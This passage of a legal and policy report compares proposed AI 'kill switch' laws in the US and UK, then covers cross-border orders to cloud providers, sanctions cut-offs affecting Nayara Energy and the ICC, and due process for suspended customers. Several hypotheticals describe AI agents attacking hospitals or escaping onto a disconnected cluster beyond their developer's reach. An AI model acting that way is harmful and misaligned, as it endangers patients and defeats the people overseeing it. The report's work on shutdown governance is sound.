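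The duty to preserve evidence improves on most cloud contracts, but it begins only with the order and binds only the company that receives it, so it may miss the logs of a customer's own agent if they are on someone else's machines. The British clause contains no such duty. An operator that obeyed it by cutting the power would lose whatever was in memory and have to write its incident report from what was left.

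The British clause is stronger on preparation. It would require data-centre operators to have shutdown equipment and secure channels for the minister's orders, and to hold regular emergency exercises. Before reopening, they would have to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another. The clause makes no exception for a shutdown ordered by mistake, so an operator that had done nothing wrong might have to complete both steps while its customers waited.

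The American bill requires companies to maintain the ability to shut a system down, but does not expressly require drills. It also excuses a violation that results from a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If a company's automatic shutdown failed during a government order, as OpenAI's did during a test in September 2026, the company might not have broken any rule. This leniency may encourage companies to admit to failures, but it gives them less reason to find them beforehand.

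The maximum penalty of $20 million a day would deter companies less the more they earned from their models. Defying an order would be ruinous for a company that earned $500 million a year from its model, the minimum for the bill to apply, because it would take in only about $1.4 million a day. But a company that earned $50 billion would take in about $137 million a day, and might lose more by obeying. The department could impose the penalty only after notice and a hearing. It could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a rich company would find a court order harder to ignore.

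### Challenging an order

Suppose the Secretary orders a shutdown at noon on a Monday. The company has until noon on Wednesday to petition for reconsideration, but the petition does not pause the order. If the company petitions at the last moment, the Secretary has until the following Monday to decide, and a failure to decide by then counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit to review it. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

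The bill also sets no end date for the order and no test for lifting it. A company could therefore have to negotiate for its product's return, as Anthropic did in June. The bill does at least require the Secretary to identify an incident that a court can examine. Its petition and review provisions apply only to the company and do not mention the customers who lose the service.

The British clause leaves much more to later decisions. It provides only that regulations "may" give a minister these powers, so the government could decline to write the regulations even if Parliament passed the clause. The seven-day report to Parliament would apply to every shutdown, and the minister would have to take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in both houses.

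The regulations could let officials close premises or turn off systems themselves if they reasonably believed that an operator was breaking, or was about to break, rules on matters such as equipment and drills. The operator would then have a right to written reasons and could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation. The clause does not expressly give the same rights to an operator that only receives a shutdown direction. That operator could seek ordinary judicial review, but English courts do not normally award compensation just because a public decision was unlawful.

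The clause also does not expressly make it a crime to ignore the direction, because its offence covers only the preparatory rules. The peers' version extends those rules to companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale, and adds a maximum sentence of two years in prison. The peers also inserted a new subsection without updating the cross-references, so those in the High Court provisions are now wrong.

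### What became of the proposals

The House of Commons debated new clause 12 on June 16, together with many other amendments. According to UK Parliament's record, Sobel told MPs that having data centres in the country allows the government to regulate them. MPs voted on only three amendments that day and rejected all three. New clause 12 was not among them, according to a summary on MP Valerie Vaz's website, so the bill left the Commons without it.

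The peers Beeban Kidron, Dido Harding and Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the clause. The Lords committee seems to have moved past the clause's place in the bill by early September, because UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) starts eight clauses later. A Lords grand committee does not hold votes, so a single objection keeps an amendment out, but peers can propose it again and vote on it at the report stage.

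Clement-Jones also proposed an alternative that would not require a system to have been compromised first. It would let the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, set safety standards for some of them and require a company to suspend a model that failed. The institute could do this if the model's capabilities posed a material risk to systems that essential activities use. The proposal comes closer to dealing with a dangerous model before it attacks anything, but the suspension would apply to providing or deploying the model, and the amendment does not mention training.

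US Congressman Ted Lieu argued in his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (August 6, 2026) that continuing break-ins by AI agents had made the bill more urgent. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### The arguments for and against

Lieu's strongest argument is that the government needs clear authority and a clear process. His office complained that the Commerce Department had "to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. A statute that names the decision-maker, the possible grounds and the court is better for both the company and the government than an improvised letter. But the argument is weaker because the bill does not clearly cover the case that prompted it.

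Other supporters compare the bill to brakes. Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, argues that developers who can shut their agents down can release them faster and win more customers. That is a good reason for a company to build an off switch, but it doesn't settle who else should be able to use it. Supporters also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters favoured a guaranteed shutdown capability, though that result doesn't measure support for the Secretary's power to order a shutdown.

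In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI worked with Sobel on the original amendment, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Clement-Jones called the powers a "vital safety net" and stressed that ministers would use them only as a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

The British government rejected the idea in September, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the same system remained available or was developed elsewhere (BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). This is a good objection to using the power against a model that runs mainly on American servers, but a much weaker one if an agent is attacking a hospital from a data centre in London. Closing the site would stop that agent at least until someone restarted it elsewhere,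 giving the hospital time to repair its defences.

ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports another criticism, that a kill switch deals with only part of Britain's problem because British companies also need to rely less on foreign technology. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, made a related point on June 16, citing the American restrictions on Fable 5 as a warning about decisions made abroad. A British power to turn systems off would not help a British hospital if the US government cut off its AI service.

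The American bill names the Secretary as the decision-maker and sets out an appeal, but it sets no deadline for deciding whether an incident has occurred and provides no compensation if the Secretary gets it wrong. One security executive's complaint that nobody had defined how an American shutdown would work was therefore only partly right.

An attacker could also use a shutdown mechanism to cause disruption. In the June debate, one MP said Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China, which could have disabled their public transport. Equipment that lets a minister close every large data centre in Britain would be an obvious target for such an attacker. The clause's secure channels and regular exercises would reduce that risk, but operators would have to protect the switch at least as carefully as the machines it controls.

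## When customer, provider and machines are in different countries

Suppose an AI agent is attacking a hospital in Lyon. It runs on rented servers in Frankfurt, the provider is American, and the customer is a company in São Paulo. French police have no direct power over the servers, the provider's headquarters or the customer.

The provider can act most easily, because its contract applies wherever it keeps its machines. In 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to Israel's defence ministry even though the company, the customer and the storage were in three different countries. If the provider in the Lyon case refuses or does not answer, French officials need either another government's help or some power over the company.

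### Where a government can enforce its orders

The basic rule is that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless international law or the other state permits it. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this rule in the *Lotus* case in 1927. A state has more freedom to make laws about what happens abroad than to enforce them there. France can make it a crime to attack a French hospital from Frankfurt, but French officers may not enter the Frankfurt data centre and shut down the server without such permission.

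A government can often avoid this limit by giving an order to a company at home. The American provider's engineers can pause the Frankfurt server from Seattle. If a US law authorises the order, American officials can enforce it with penalties in the United States, without going to Germany. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, distinguishes between Washington making an American company cut off a foreign customer and making it hand over data that it holds abroad. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic was an example of the first. The November 2026 chip rule works more indirectly, through foreign data centres' need for American chips.

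France has less leverage. It can give orders to the provider's French subsidiary, but the subsidiary might only sell services and have no access to the Frankfurt machines.

A court with power over a company can also affect what it does in other countries. In June 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. Later that year a federal judge in California barred enforcement of the order in the United States. The order still bound Google in Canada, where it does business.

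### Asking another country for help

The main cooperation channels belong to criminal procedure, so French investigators need a suspected crime, though not a named suspect.

Mutual legal assistance is the traditional channel. A French judge's request goes to the US Justice Department, whose lawyers check it and ask an American court to order the provider to produce the evidence. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. A European Investigation Order from France to Germany is quicker. The German authorities normally have 30 days to accept it and another 90 to carry it out, but they should decide within 24 hours, if possible, on urgent steps to protect evidence.

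Mutual legal assistance can stop a workload, because the country that receives the request may use its own powers to seize the machines. In January 2012 Dutch investigators seized 60 servers used by the file-sharing company Megaupload, at the request of the United States. The hosting company, LeaseWeb, kept another 630 for about a year and then wiped them, saying that nobody had asked it to preserve them. A request should therefore cover any machines that investigators leave behind.

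The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, offers a faster way to protect evidence. About 80 countries have joined, including France, Germany, Brazil, Japan and the United States. Each must have a contact point available 24 hours a day. French police could ask their German counterparts to have the provider preserve stored data while France prepares a formal request. Germany would then have to keep the data safe for at least 60 days. The convention requires countries to act quickly but sets no deadline in hours for preserving the data.

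The CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018, settled a dispute over whether Microsoft had to give American investigators emails it stored in Ireland. A provider under US jurisdiction must preserve or disclose data it controls, wherever the data is stored. The act also allows agreements under which investigators in one country send orders directly to providers in the other. Chavez notes that agreements with the United Kingdom and Australia are in force. If the agent had attacked a hospital in London, British investigators could have sent an order directly to the American provider.

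British authorities sent about 20,000 orders under their agreement in its first two years, almost all of them to intercept communications. An interception order is useful only while the target keeps communicating, so investigators may have a reason to leave a workload running.

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since August 18, 2026. Under it, a French judge can send an order for data to the provider's designated office or representative in the EU, even if the provider is American and stores the data elsewhere. The provider normally has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. An imminent threat to someone's life or safety counts as an emergency, so an attack that endangers patients should qualify.

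A separate preservation order requires the provider to keep data for 60 days, and the authorities can extend this by 30 days. If a business customer controls the data, investigators should normally send a production order to the customer. They can send it to the cloud provider instead if they cannot identify the customer or if contacting the customer might harm the investigation.

| Channel | What it delivers | How fast | Effect on a running job |
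|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | Evidence, and sometimes a seizure | Often months | Stops it only if the other country seizes the machines or blocks access |
| Budapest preservation request | Stored data, kept for at least 60 days | Contact at any hour, but no fixed deadline | None |
| CLOUD Act warrant | Data the provider controls, including abroad | As the court or warrant requires | None |
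| Order under a CLOUD Act agreement | Data or intercepted communications | As the order requires | None |
| e-Evidence production order | Data | Ten days, or eight hours in an emergency | None |
| e-Evidence preservation order | Stored data, kept for 60 days or longer | Without undue delay | None |

According to the official explanatory report to the Budapest Convention, preserving data does not necessarily mean making it inaccessible to its legitimate users. A provider can therefore comply by copying a disk while the agent keeps running. The convention's preservation rules cover data that is already stored, so a request may not secure what is in memory unless the police ask for a snapshot and local law allows it.

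These channels often also require secrecy. A provider that halts a job as soon as it receives an order could alert the suspect, so it should ask the investigators first, unless waiting would put people in danger.

French police who want the attack to stop should therefore ask the German contact point to preserve the evidence and, at the same time, phone the provider's security team, which can suspend the customer under its contract. If the provider refuses, the German authorities may be able to use their own cybersecurity law to order it to act.

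### Nayara Energy and the EU's sanctions

On July 18, 2025, the EU put sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company in which Russia's Rosneft holds 49.13% of the shares. Nayara owns about 8% of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. Microsoft, an American provider, applied the sanctions by cutting off services that included email and the messaging program Teams. Nayara complained that it could not get at its own data.

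The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* dates Microsoft's cut-off of Nayara's services to Monday, July 28. The cut-off may have come earlier, because the Delhi High Court issued notice to Microsoft on Nayara's petition that same day, which would have been remarkably fast. On Wednesday, July 30, Microsoft announced that it had restored the services and was talking with the EU about continuing them (Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025)).

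Nayara had sued under India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act, which lets a court temporarily protect one side while a contract dispute goes to arbitration. It sought an interim injunction to restore service. Microsoft reconnected it before the hearing, and Nayara withdrew its petition, as Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*. The court said Nayara could return if the problems recurred and told Microsoft to deal with any further concerns, according to WorldECR (2025).

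The court therefore never decided whether the sanctions had required Microsoft to act. Nayara said Microsoft had relied solely on its "unilateral interpretation" of them. EU sanctions bind people and companies from the EU, and anyone acting on EU territory. They also bind other companies for business they do at least partly in the EU. An Indian subsidiary serving an Indian refinery from India would normally fall outside the sanctions, but they could apply if the service depended on a European subsidiary, European staff or a data centre in Europe.

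A provider in this position should work out which of its companies supplies the service, and from where, before it disconnects a customer. It can also ask the authorities that apply the sanctions whether they require a halt. Microsoft's talks with the EU may have helped to restore Nayara's service, but Microsoft had already cut off the refinery by then. The lawsuit probably helped too, since service returned two days after the court's notice.

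### The prosecutor's email at the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes and genocide. In February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that allowed sanctions over the court's investigations of the United States and its allies. The US government used the order to sanction the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

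In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss service. But Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court since February, throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, and had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to journalists, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

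On February 10, 2026, Microsoft's Hugh Milward told British MPs that the ICC, not Microsoft, had decided to terminate Khan's access, according to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He compared the court to Parliament, which decides which of its members and staff can use its email. Chavez writes that Microsoft later corrected this testimony as inaccurate, after reporting indicated that the company had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose its service entirely.

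If that reporting is right, much of both versions can be true. The court may itself have disabled the account, and Microsoft may never have suspended the court, but the court acted under threat of losing all its Microsoft services. This also makes a legal challenge harder, because a customer has a weaker case over an account its own administrator closed than over a suspension by the provider. An organisation that receives such a warning should ask for it in writing, with the legal ground.

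To prepare for further US sanctions, the International Criminal Court had stopped using Microsoft's software by September 2026 (Nieuws.nl, *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft*, 2026). On October 9 the United States put the whole court on its sanctions list. American companies must now block any court property they hold, subject to licences and exceptions (Mr. Sanctions, *October 9, 2026*, 2026). The same day, the Treasury Department's sanctions office issued a licence for certain telecommunications and business software (OFAC, *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses*, 2026).

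The Coalition for the ICC's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) describes a six-month wind-down period, which would end around April 2027. That gives a customer time to move its data and programs, so it would be a poor way to halt a dangerous workload.

### Japan's law on attacking servers abroad

A government can also reach into a foreign server itself. In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed a law on "active cyber defence" that allows officials to enter a computer involved in an attack and disable the harmful software, even if the computer is abroad. The government had 18 months to bring these powers into force, until late November 2026. The procedure is as follows:

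1. The police find traffic or software that someone is using, or appears to be using, for a cyberattack. There must be an urgent need to act because leaving it alone could cause serious harm to people or property.
2. If the server appears to be abroad, only officers of the National Police Agency can act, and they must first consult the foreign minister through the head of the agency.
3. The officers need prior approval from an independent oversight commission. If there is no time to get it, they can act and notify the commission afterwards.
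4. The officers can tell the server's administrator to remove the danger, or do it themselves over the network, for example by deleting a malicious program.
5. If the attack is highly organised, appears to come from a foreign actor and requires the military's special abilities, the prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces to act jointly with the police. The military also has to consult the foreign minister and obtain the commission's approval.

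If the agent in Frankfurt were attacking a hospital in Osaka, Japanese police could use this law on suspicion, without identifying the customer. The law would not help against a training run in Frankfurt that was not attacking anyone.

Japanese approval for an operation on machines in Germany does not amount to German consent. Japan's government has argued that some operations would not violate another country's sovereignty, and that necessity could excuse others under international law. A state can rely on necessity only if it faces a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest, has no other way to protect that interest, and avoids seriously harming the other country's essential interests.

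That argument is strongest if the server's owner is hostile or unreachable and the local government won't help, but weak if a well-known cloud company would pause the job after a phone call. The provider can also see what else is running on the machine, while police entering from outside might delete evidence or disrupt another customer's service. Japanese officials should therefore normally contact the provider and the German authorities first, and record the replies in case Japan has to act alone.

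### When two governments give opposite orders

Suppose the US government orders an American provider to cut off a Brazilian company whose machines in Frankfurt also run an ambulance dispatch system. A German court then orders the provider to keep the dispatch system running. The provider cannot fully obey both orders, but it has several options.

| Option | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
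|---|---|---|
| Obey the country that can impose the heavier penalty | Quick, and limits the company's own losses | Breaks the other order and may endanger people who depend on the service |
| Ask for a licence or an exemption | Can make it lawful to satisfy both governments | May take too long, and the order usually applies in the meantime |
| Challenge one order in court | A judge may narrow or cancel it | Expensive, and the judge may not pause the order |
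| Stop only the suspicious job | Protects the dispatch system | Works only if the provider can separate the jobs and the order allows it |
| Let the customer move elsewhere | Keeps lawful services running | Also lets a dangerous agent move |

If the danger comes from one agent, the narrow halt is the best first step, because German judges have little reason to protect the attack itself. But sanctions target the customer, whatever its machines are doing. If sanctions require the halt, the provider should immediately seek a licence for the dispatch system and tell each government about the other's order.

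Procedures for handling conflicts between countries' laws are more developed for data demands than for orders to stop a workload. A provider can object to an e-Evidence production order within ten days if complying would break another country's law. Under the CLOUD Act, a provider can ask a US court within 14 days to cancel or change a demand for data that would break foreign law, but only if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States and the foreign country has an agreement with Washington. Neither procedure covers an order to stop a workload.

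#### Blocking statutes

A blocking statute forbids companies to obey certain foreign laws. Al-Haq's *Defending Justice* (2025) explains that the EU's statute, which dates from 1996, prohibits people and companies in the EU from complying, directly or indirectly, with the foreign sanctions listed in its annex. Those are American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, so the statute would not cover a US order to stop a suspicious training run in Frankfurt.

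In 2018 Telekom Deutschland ended the phone and internet contracts of an Iranian bank's Hamburg branch, shortly after the United States renewed sanctions on the bank. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the statute normally lets a company end such a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests that the company was obeying sanctions listed in the statute, it must prove it had another reason. The national court must also consider whether keeping the contract would cost the company too much.

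Supporters want the EU to add the American sanctions on the ICC to the annex to its blocking statute, and *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026) argues that the European Commission should do so before the American licence expires. This would give European companies a legal reason to keep serving the court. But it would not protect them from American penalties, so a company with a large US business would face punishment whichever law it obeyed. It could ask the Commission for permission to comply with the sanctions if not complying would cause serious damage. The statute also does not bind an American parent company, which may control the software that its European subsidiary sells.

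On November 9, 2026, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called the statute a last resort, and the Commission had set no date for using it, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026).

#### Locally controlled clouds

Customers can also try to avoid the conflict by buying a "sovereign cloud", a service controlled by people or companies in their own region. According to Chavez, EU residents run AWS's European version. Microsoft has promised to challenge orders to suspend its European operations, and to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if Microsoft had to stop those operations. Google offers a version with no connection to outside networks.

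These arrangements make a foreign cut-off slower and harder to hide, and give the customer grounds to contest it. Customers can also hold their own encryption keys, so a provider ordered to produce stored files can hand over only encrypted data. But Chavez points out that a sanctions order overrides any contract, and that even a service with European owners may depend on American chips, software and updates. A system that can run disconnected avoids an immediate shutdown but will eventually need repairs and security fixes.

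The European Commission proposed a stronger version in June 2026. Its Cloud and AI Development Act would sort services into four levels, and the highest would require control of the whole supply chain, free from interference by non-EU countries. Public bodies would have to use higher levels for more sensitive work. Chavez considers this an incomplete and possibly counterproductive answer that could cost billions of euros. He would rather have the US government promise to limit itself, for example by giving allies notice and a chance to fix a problem before an ordinary cut-off, with a faster procedure for emergencies. Such a promise would be cheaper, but a later president could withdraw it unless Congress made it law.

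Local control also changes who can stop a dangerous workload. If an agent escapes on a disconnected cluster in Frankfurt, the American company that built the software may be unable to pause the agent. The local operator then needs its own monitoring, staff who can halt a job at night, and a contract that allows them to.

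## Notice, appeal and restoration for the suspended customer

In the United States, a suspended customer's rights depend on whether the provider chose to stop the workload or a government required it to, so the customer needs to find out which happened. The constitutional right to due process, meaning notice and a fair hearing, binds the government but not private companies. A provider that acts on its own initiative owes the customer only what the contract and any relevant statute require, and the main cloud contracts require little more than a notice.

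### Appealing to the provider

The owner of a suspended Google Cloud project can appeal by signing in, opening the Appeals page and explaining what the project is for and how they have fixed the problem. Google aims to reply within two business days "in most cases". Only the owner can open the page, so an engineer on call at night may be unable to file the appeal.

Google accepts that its algorithms may occasionally flag something a customer is doing on purpose, and it then asks for a business justification. An AI company with an unusual training run should have that justification ready before starting. It should also keep its training logs outside the account, because a suspension can block access to the records that would show the job was harmless. A customer can regain access to its data only by appealing.

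If someone reports that a customer's machines are attacking others, AWS emails the customer an abuse notice and expects a reply within 24 hours explaining what the customer has done to stop it. Without such a reply, AWS may block the machines or suspend the account. A customer whose account is already suspended has to open a case with AWS's support staff. The customer agreement sets no deadline for the staff to answer and does not guarantee a review by someone who wasn't involved in the suspension.

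Some customers report that a suspension locks them out of the tools they need to fix the problem. In April 2026, vince5959 wrote in a thread on Google Cloud's community forum (*Urgent*, 2026) that Google had suspended a project because it believed someone had hijacked it. The owner was ready to revoke the stolen keys but could no longer get into the project. The owner's app was down, and clients were asking for refunds. Google's safety team made contact after six days. Another customer in the thread had waited two weeks for a reply to an appeal, and a third had been offline for three weeks.

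A fourth customer, whose service produced payslips required by Korean law, appealed three times in a week and listed 23 repairs, but still had no decision on the eighth day. The customer tried to copy the data to a new project, but the suspension blocked every tool for reading it. The customer therefore asked Google for read-only access or a single export, with all computing left off.

That request is sensible because an attack cannot resume if nothing is running. A provider would have good reason to refuse it only for dangerous material, such as stolen passwords or the weights of a hacking model, and could still release the payslips.

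The notice may not help the customer find the fault. In the post *Project Suspended for “Hijacked Resources”*, another customer reports that Google did not identify the credentials or machines it suspected. The customer offered to replace every key and delete anything unauthorised, but could do neither during the suspension.

These posts give the customers' side, and people whose appeals go smoothly have little reason to write about them. The posts show what can happen when Google misses its two-day target, but not how often it does.

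In an older post, the data journalist Fred Trotter described similar problems. Google's warning identified his project by a number he did not recognise, which delayed him by about a day, and he could not find the appeal button. He got his access back less than four hours after complaining on Twitter. Trotter also pointed out that an attacker could exploit automatic suspensions by hacking one server and sending obvious attack traffic from it, provoking Google into taking the victim's whole project offline.

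### The EU's statement of reasons

European law gives some suspended customers a right to an explanation. Since February 2024, Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act has required hosting services to send a statement of reasons when they restrict a customer because the customer's information is illegal or breaks their terms. The statement must arrive no later than the restriction takes effect, and must explain:

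- what the provider has restricted, where and for how long
- the facts it relied on, and where relevant whether it acted on someone's report or its own investigation
- whether it used automated tools to detect the problem or make the decision
- which law or contract term it believes the customer broke, and why
- how the customer can challenge the decision

The duty covers small providers as well as large ones, and American providers when they serve customers in the EU. Cloud storage and web hosting count as hosting. A colocation landlord probably does not provide a hosting service, because the customer's own machines store the data.

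It is less clear whether Article 17 covers a suspension over what a job is doing. Malware found on a customer's disk is plainly information. If an agent starts scanning other networks, the provider could argue that it acted because of the traffic rather than anything the customer had stored. The customer could reply that the agent's code is information too, and that the act's definition of illegal content includes information that is unlawful "in relation to an activity". A suspension for unpaid bills falls outside the article.

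The provider does not have to send a statement if it has no electronic contact details for the customer, or if it is removing deceptive commercial content sent in bulk, such as spam. Article 17 also does not apply when an authority orders the provider to act against illegal content. A separate article then requires the provider to tell the customer about the order when it carries out the order, or at a time the authority sets. Article 17 has no general exception for emergencies, but the provider does not need one because it can suspend the customer and explain why at the same time.

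Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act does not require anyone to reconsider a decision to suspend a customer. The act gives users of online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, a right to an internal complaint procedure, but most cloud services are not platforms in this sense. Their customers can complain to the national regulator or go to court.

### When the government orders the halt

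In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court set out the usual test for how much of a hearing the government owes someone, and when. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits and argued that officials should have given him a hearing before they stopped the payments. The Court disagreed, because he could respond in writing beforehand and have a full hearing later, with back payments if he won. It weighed three factors:

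- **The private interest:** what the person stands to lose, and for how long.
- **The risk of error:** how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong decision, and how much a better one would help.
- **The government's interest:** what it is trying to protect, and what extra procedure would cost.

The hearing normally has to come before a final loss. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that a genuine emergency can justify holding it afterwards, but that a general appeal to national security is not enough. One such emergency is the risk that a suspected terrorist group will move its money before the government can freeze it.

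Suppose Congress lets a federal official order cloud providers to halt suspicious workloads. The official halts a drug company's training run because a detector flagged it, but the company is only training a protein-folding model.

The suspended company has a private property interest in its computing contract and its data. Pausing one job for four hours would do it little harm, but closing its whole account for a month might bankrupt it.

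The company's claim also depends on whom the order targets. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government withdrew a nursing home's certification, and the residents claimed a right to a hearing because they would have to move. The Supreme Court held that they had no such right, because the decision affected them only indirectly. A customer named in an order therefore has a much stronger claim than one who loses service because the official closed the whole data centre.

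In the earlier example of a detector that searched for rare dangerous workloads, about nine in ten alerts were false, so an official who relied only on such alerts would usually halt a harmless job. Asking the customer takes little effort and may settle the question, as the team's own logs did in the ROME incident. A call to the drug company would provide more new information than a second look at the same detector readings.

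**The government's interest.** If an AI agent is breaking into a hospital, the official cannot wait for a hearing. A warning might also let a dishonest customer copy the model elsewhere and delete the evidence. But if a training run has three months left and the customer is a known company with a published address, the official usually has time to send the company the evidence against it and wait a day or two for an answer.

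A court would probably accept an immediate pause if an attack seemed to be under way, as long as the customer soon got the reasons and a real chance to answer them. Once the job has stopped and someone has copied the evidence, the customer can no longer destroy it, so the case for delaying the hearing weakens as the customer's losses grow.

### When the government freezes assets first

Courts have dealt with similar problems when the government froze assets on suspicion or relied on secret evidence. The closest parallel to halting a workload during an investigation is the Treasury Department's freeze on KindHearts, an Ohio charity. Treasury took more than a year to give the charity even a provisional explanation. The judge ruled in *KindHearts v. Geithner* (2009) that this violated due process, and in 2010 required Treasury to declassify or summarise its evidence or, if that was not possible,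 let a lawyer with a security clearance see it on the charity's behalf.

The federal appeals court for the western states took a similar view in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012). It accepted that Treasury could freeze the Oregon charity's assets without warning and rely on secret evidence. But Treasury had disclosed only one of its three reasons for putting the charity on a sanctions list, and had not offered a summary of the secret evidence or let a lawyer with a security clearance see it. The court found that this violated due process but let the listing stand, because a fair procedure would not have changed the result.

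Like the KindHearts judge, the appeals court held that Treasury should have obtained a warrant, because a freeze is a seizure of property under the Fourth Amendment. A customer could make the same argument if an official ordered a provider to lock the customer's data and model weights.

*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) concerned an American company owned by two Chinese nationals. It had bought wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them after a national security review. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before it lost its property. In August 2026 the same court applied a similar requirement to Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company.

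An official who halts a workload could follow these rulings without revealing how a secret detector works. The official might need to tell the customer only that its cluster's power use on Tuesday night looked like training, although the customer had declared only inference. The customer could then produce its job records for that night.

### Pressure behind the scenes

An official may also pressure a provider without giving an order. In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), Sheriff Tom Dart of Cook County, Illinois, had written to Visa and Mastercard demanding that they stop handling payments for Backpage, a website that carried adult advertisements. He hinted at legal consequences, and both companies cut the site off within days. A federal appeals court ordered him to stop, holding that the First Amendment bars officials from suppressing speech by threatening the companies a speaker depends on.

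The Supreme Court took the same approach in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered an insurer leniency on other violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously held that an official may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it into punishing views the official dislikes. It considered the official's tone and powers, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing.

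These cases may not help the owner of a halted computing job, because they protect speech. Some American courts have treated published source code as speech, but an official who wants to stop a software agent from breaking into a hospital is objecting to what the code does. A training run does not usually express an opinion. The cases would apply if the official wanted the provider to drop a developer for criticising the government.

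To claim due process after a private provider suspends a workload, the customer has to show that the suspension was really the government's act. Under *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), this normally requires coercion, or encouragement so strong that the law treats the choice as the government's own. A request that the provider could have refused would not qualify, but a threat to cancel the provider's federal contracts might. The customer also needs evidence that the pressure caused the suspension.

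### Anthropic's supply-chain cases

Two courts reached opposite conclusions in 2026 about whether the government could act against Anthropic before hearing from it. The company's contracts barred the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Secretary Pete Hegseth told military contractors to stop dealing with it. The department then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. One of them requires challenges to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

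Neither designation halted a rented workload, but one reason the department gave, its fear that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation, would also matter to a cloud customer.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond first. She found that the company stood to lose its reputation and its right to compete for government work, and that the risk of error was high because the department had misunderstood the technology. Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a Claude model once it is running on the department's systems, and could have explained this if asked. There was also no emergency, since the department controls when it installs each new model. The judge also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism.

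On September 25, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 procurement law in that case normally requires notice before an exclusion, but lets an agency delay the notice for "an urgent national security interest". The majority held that the department had met its constitutional duty by notifying Anthropic promptly and then giving it a fair opportunity to object.

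Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from the opinion. Hegseth made his decision on March 3, and Anthropic received an email about it the next day. The department sent its supporting material on March 19, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on June 3. The majority held that any mistake in not giving notice earlier was harmless, because Anthropic had since made its case and lost.

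That reasoning is worrying for anyone whose workload the government halts by mistake. Officials have little reason to listen early if a later hearing excuses their failure to do so, particularly when the person who made the decision also hears the appeal. Anthropic had other customers during the 11 weeks between the supporting material and Hegseth's answer, but a start-up whose only cluster was switched off might not last that long.

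The rulings conflict partly because the statutes are worded differently. The D.C. Circuit said it did not disagree with Judge Lin's reading of the other, narrower law. But the two courts also disagreed about whether the department had needed to act so quickly. An official who halts a workload before a hearing should therefore record why the halt could not wait. The customer should ask for the evidence and answer every point in writing, so that a court can see what an earlier hearing might have changed.

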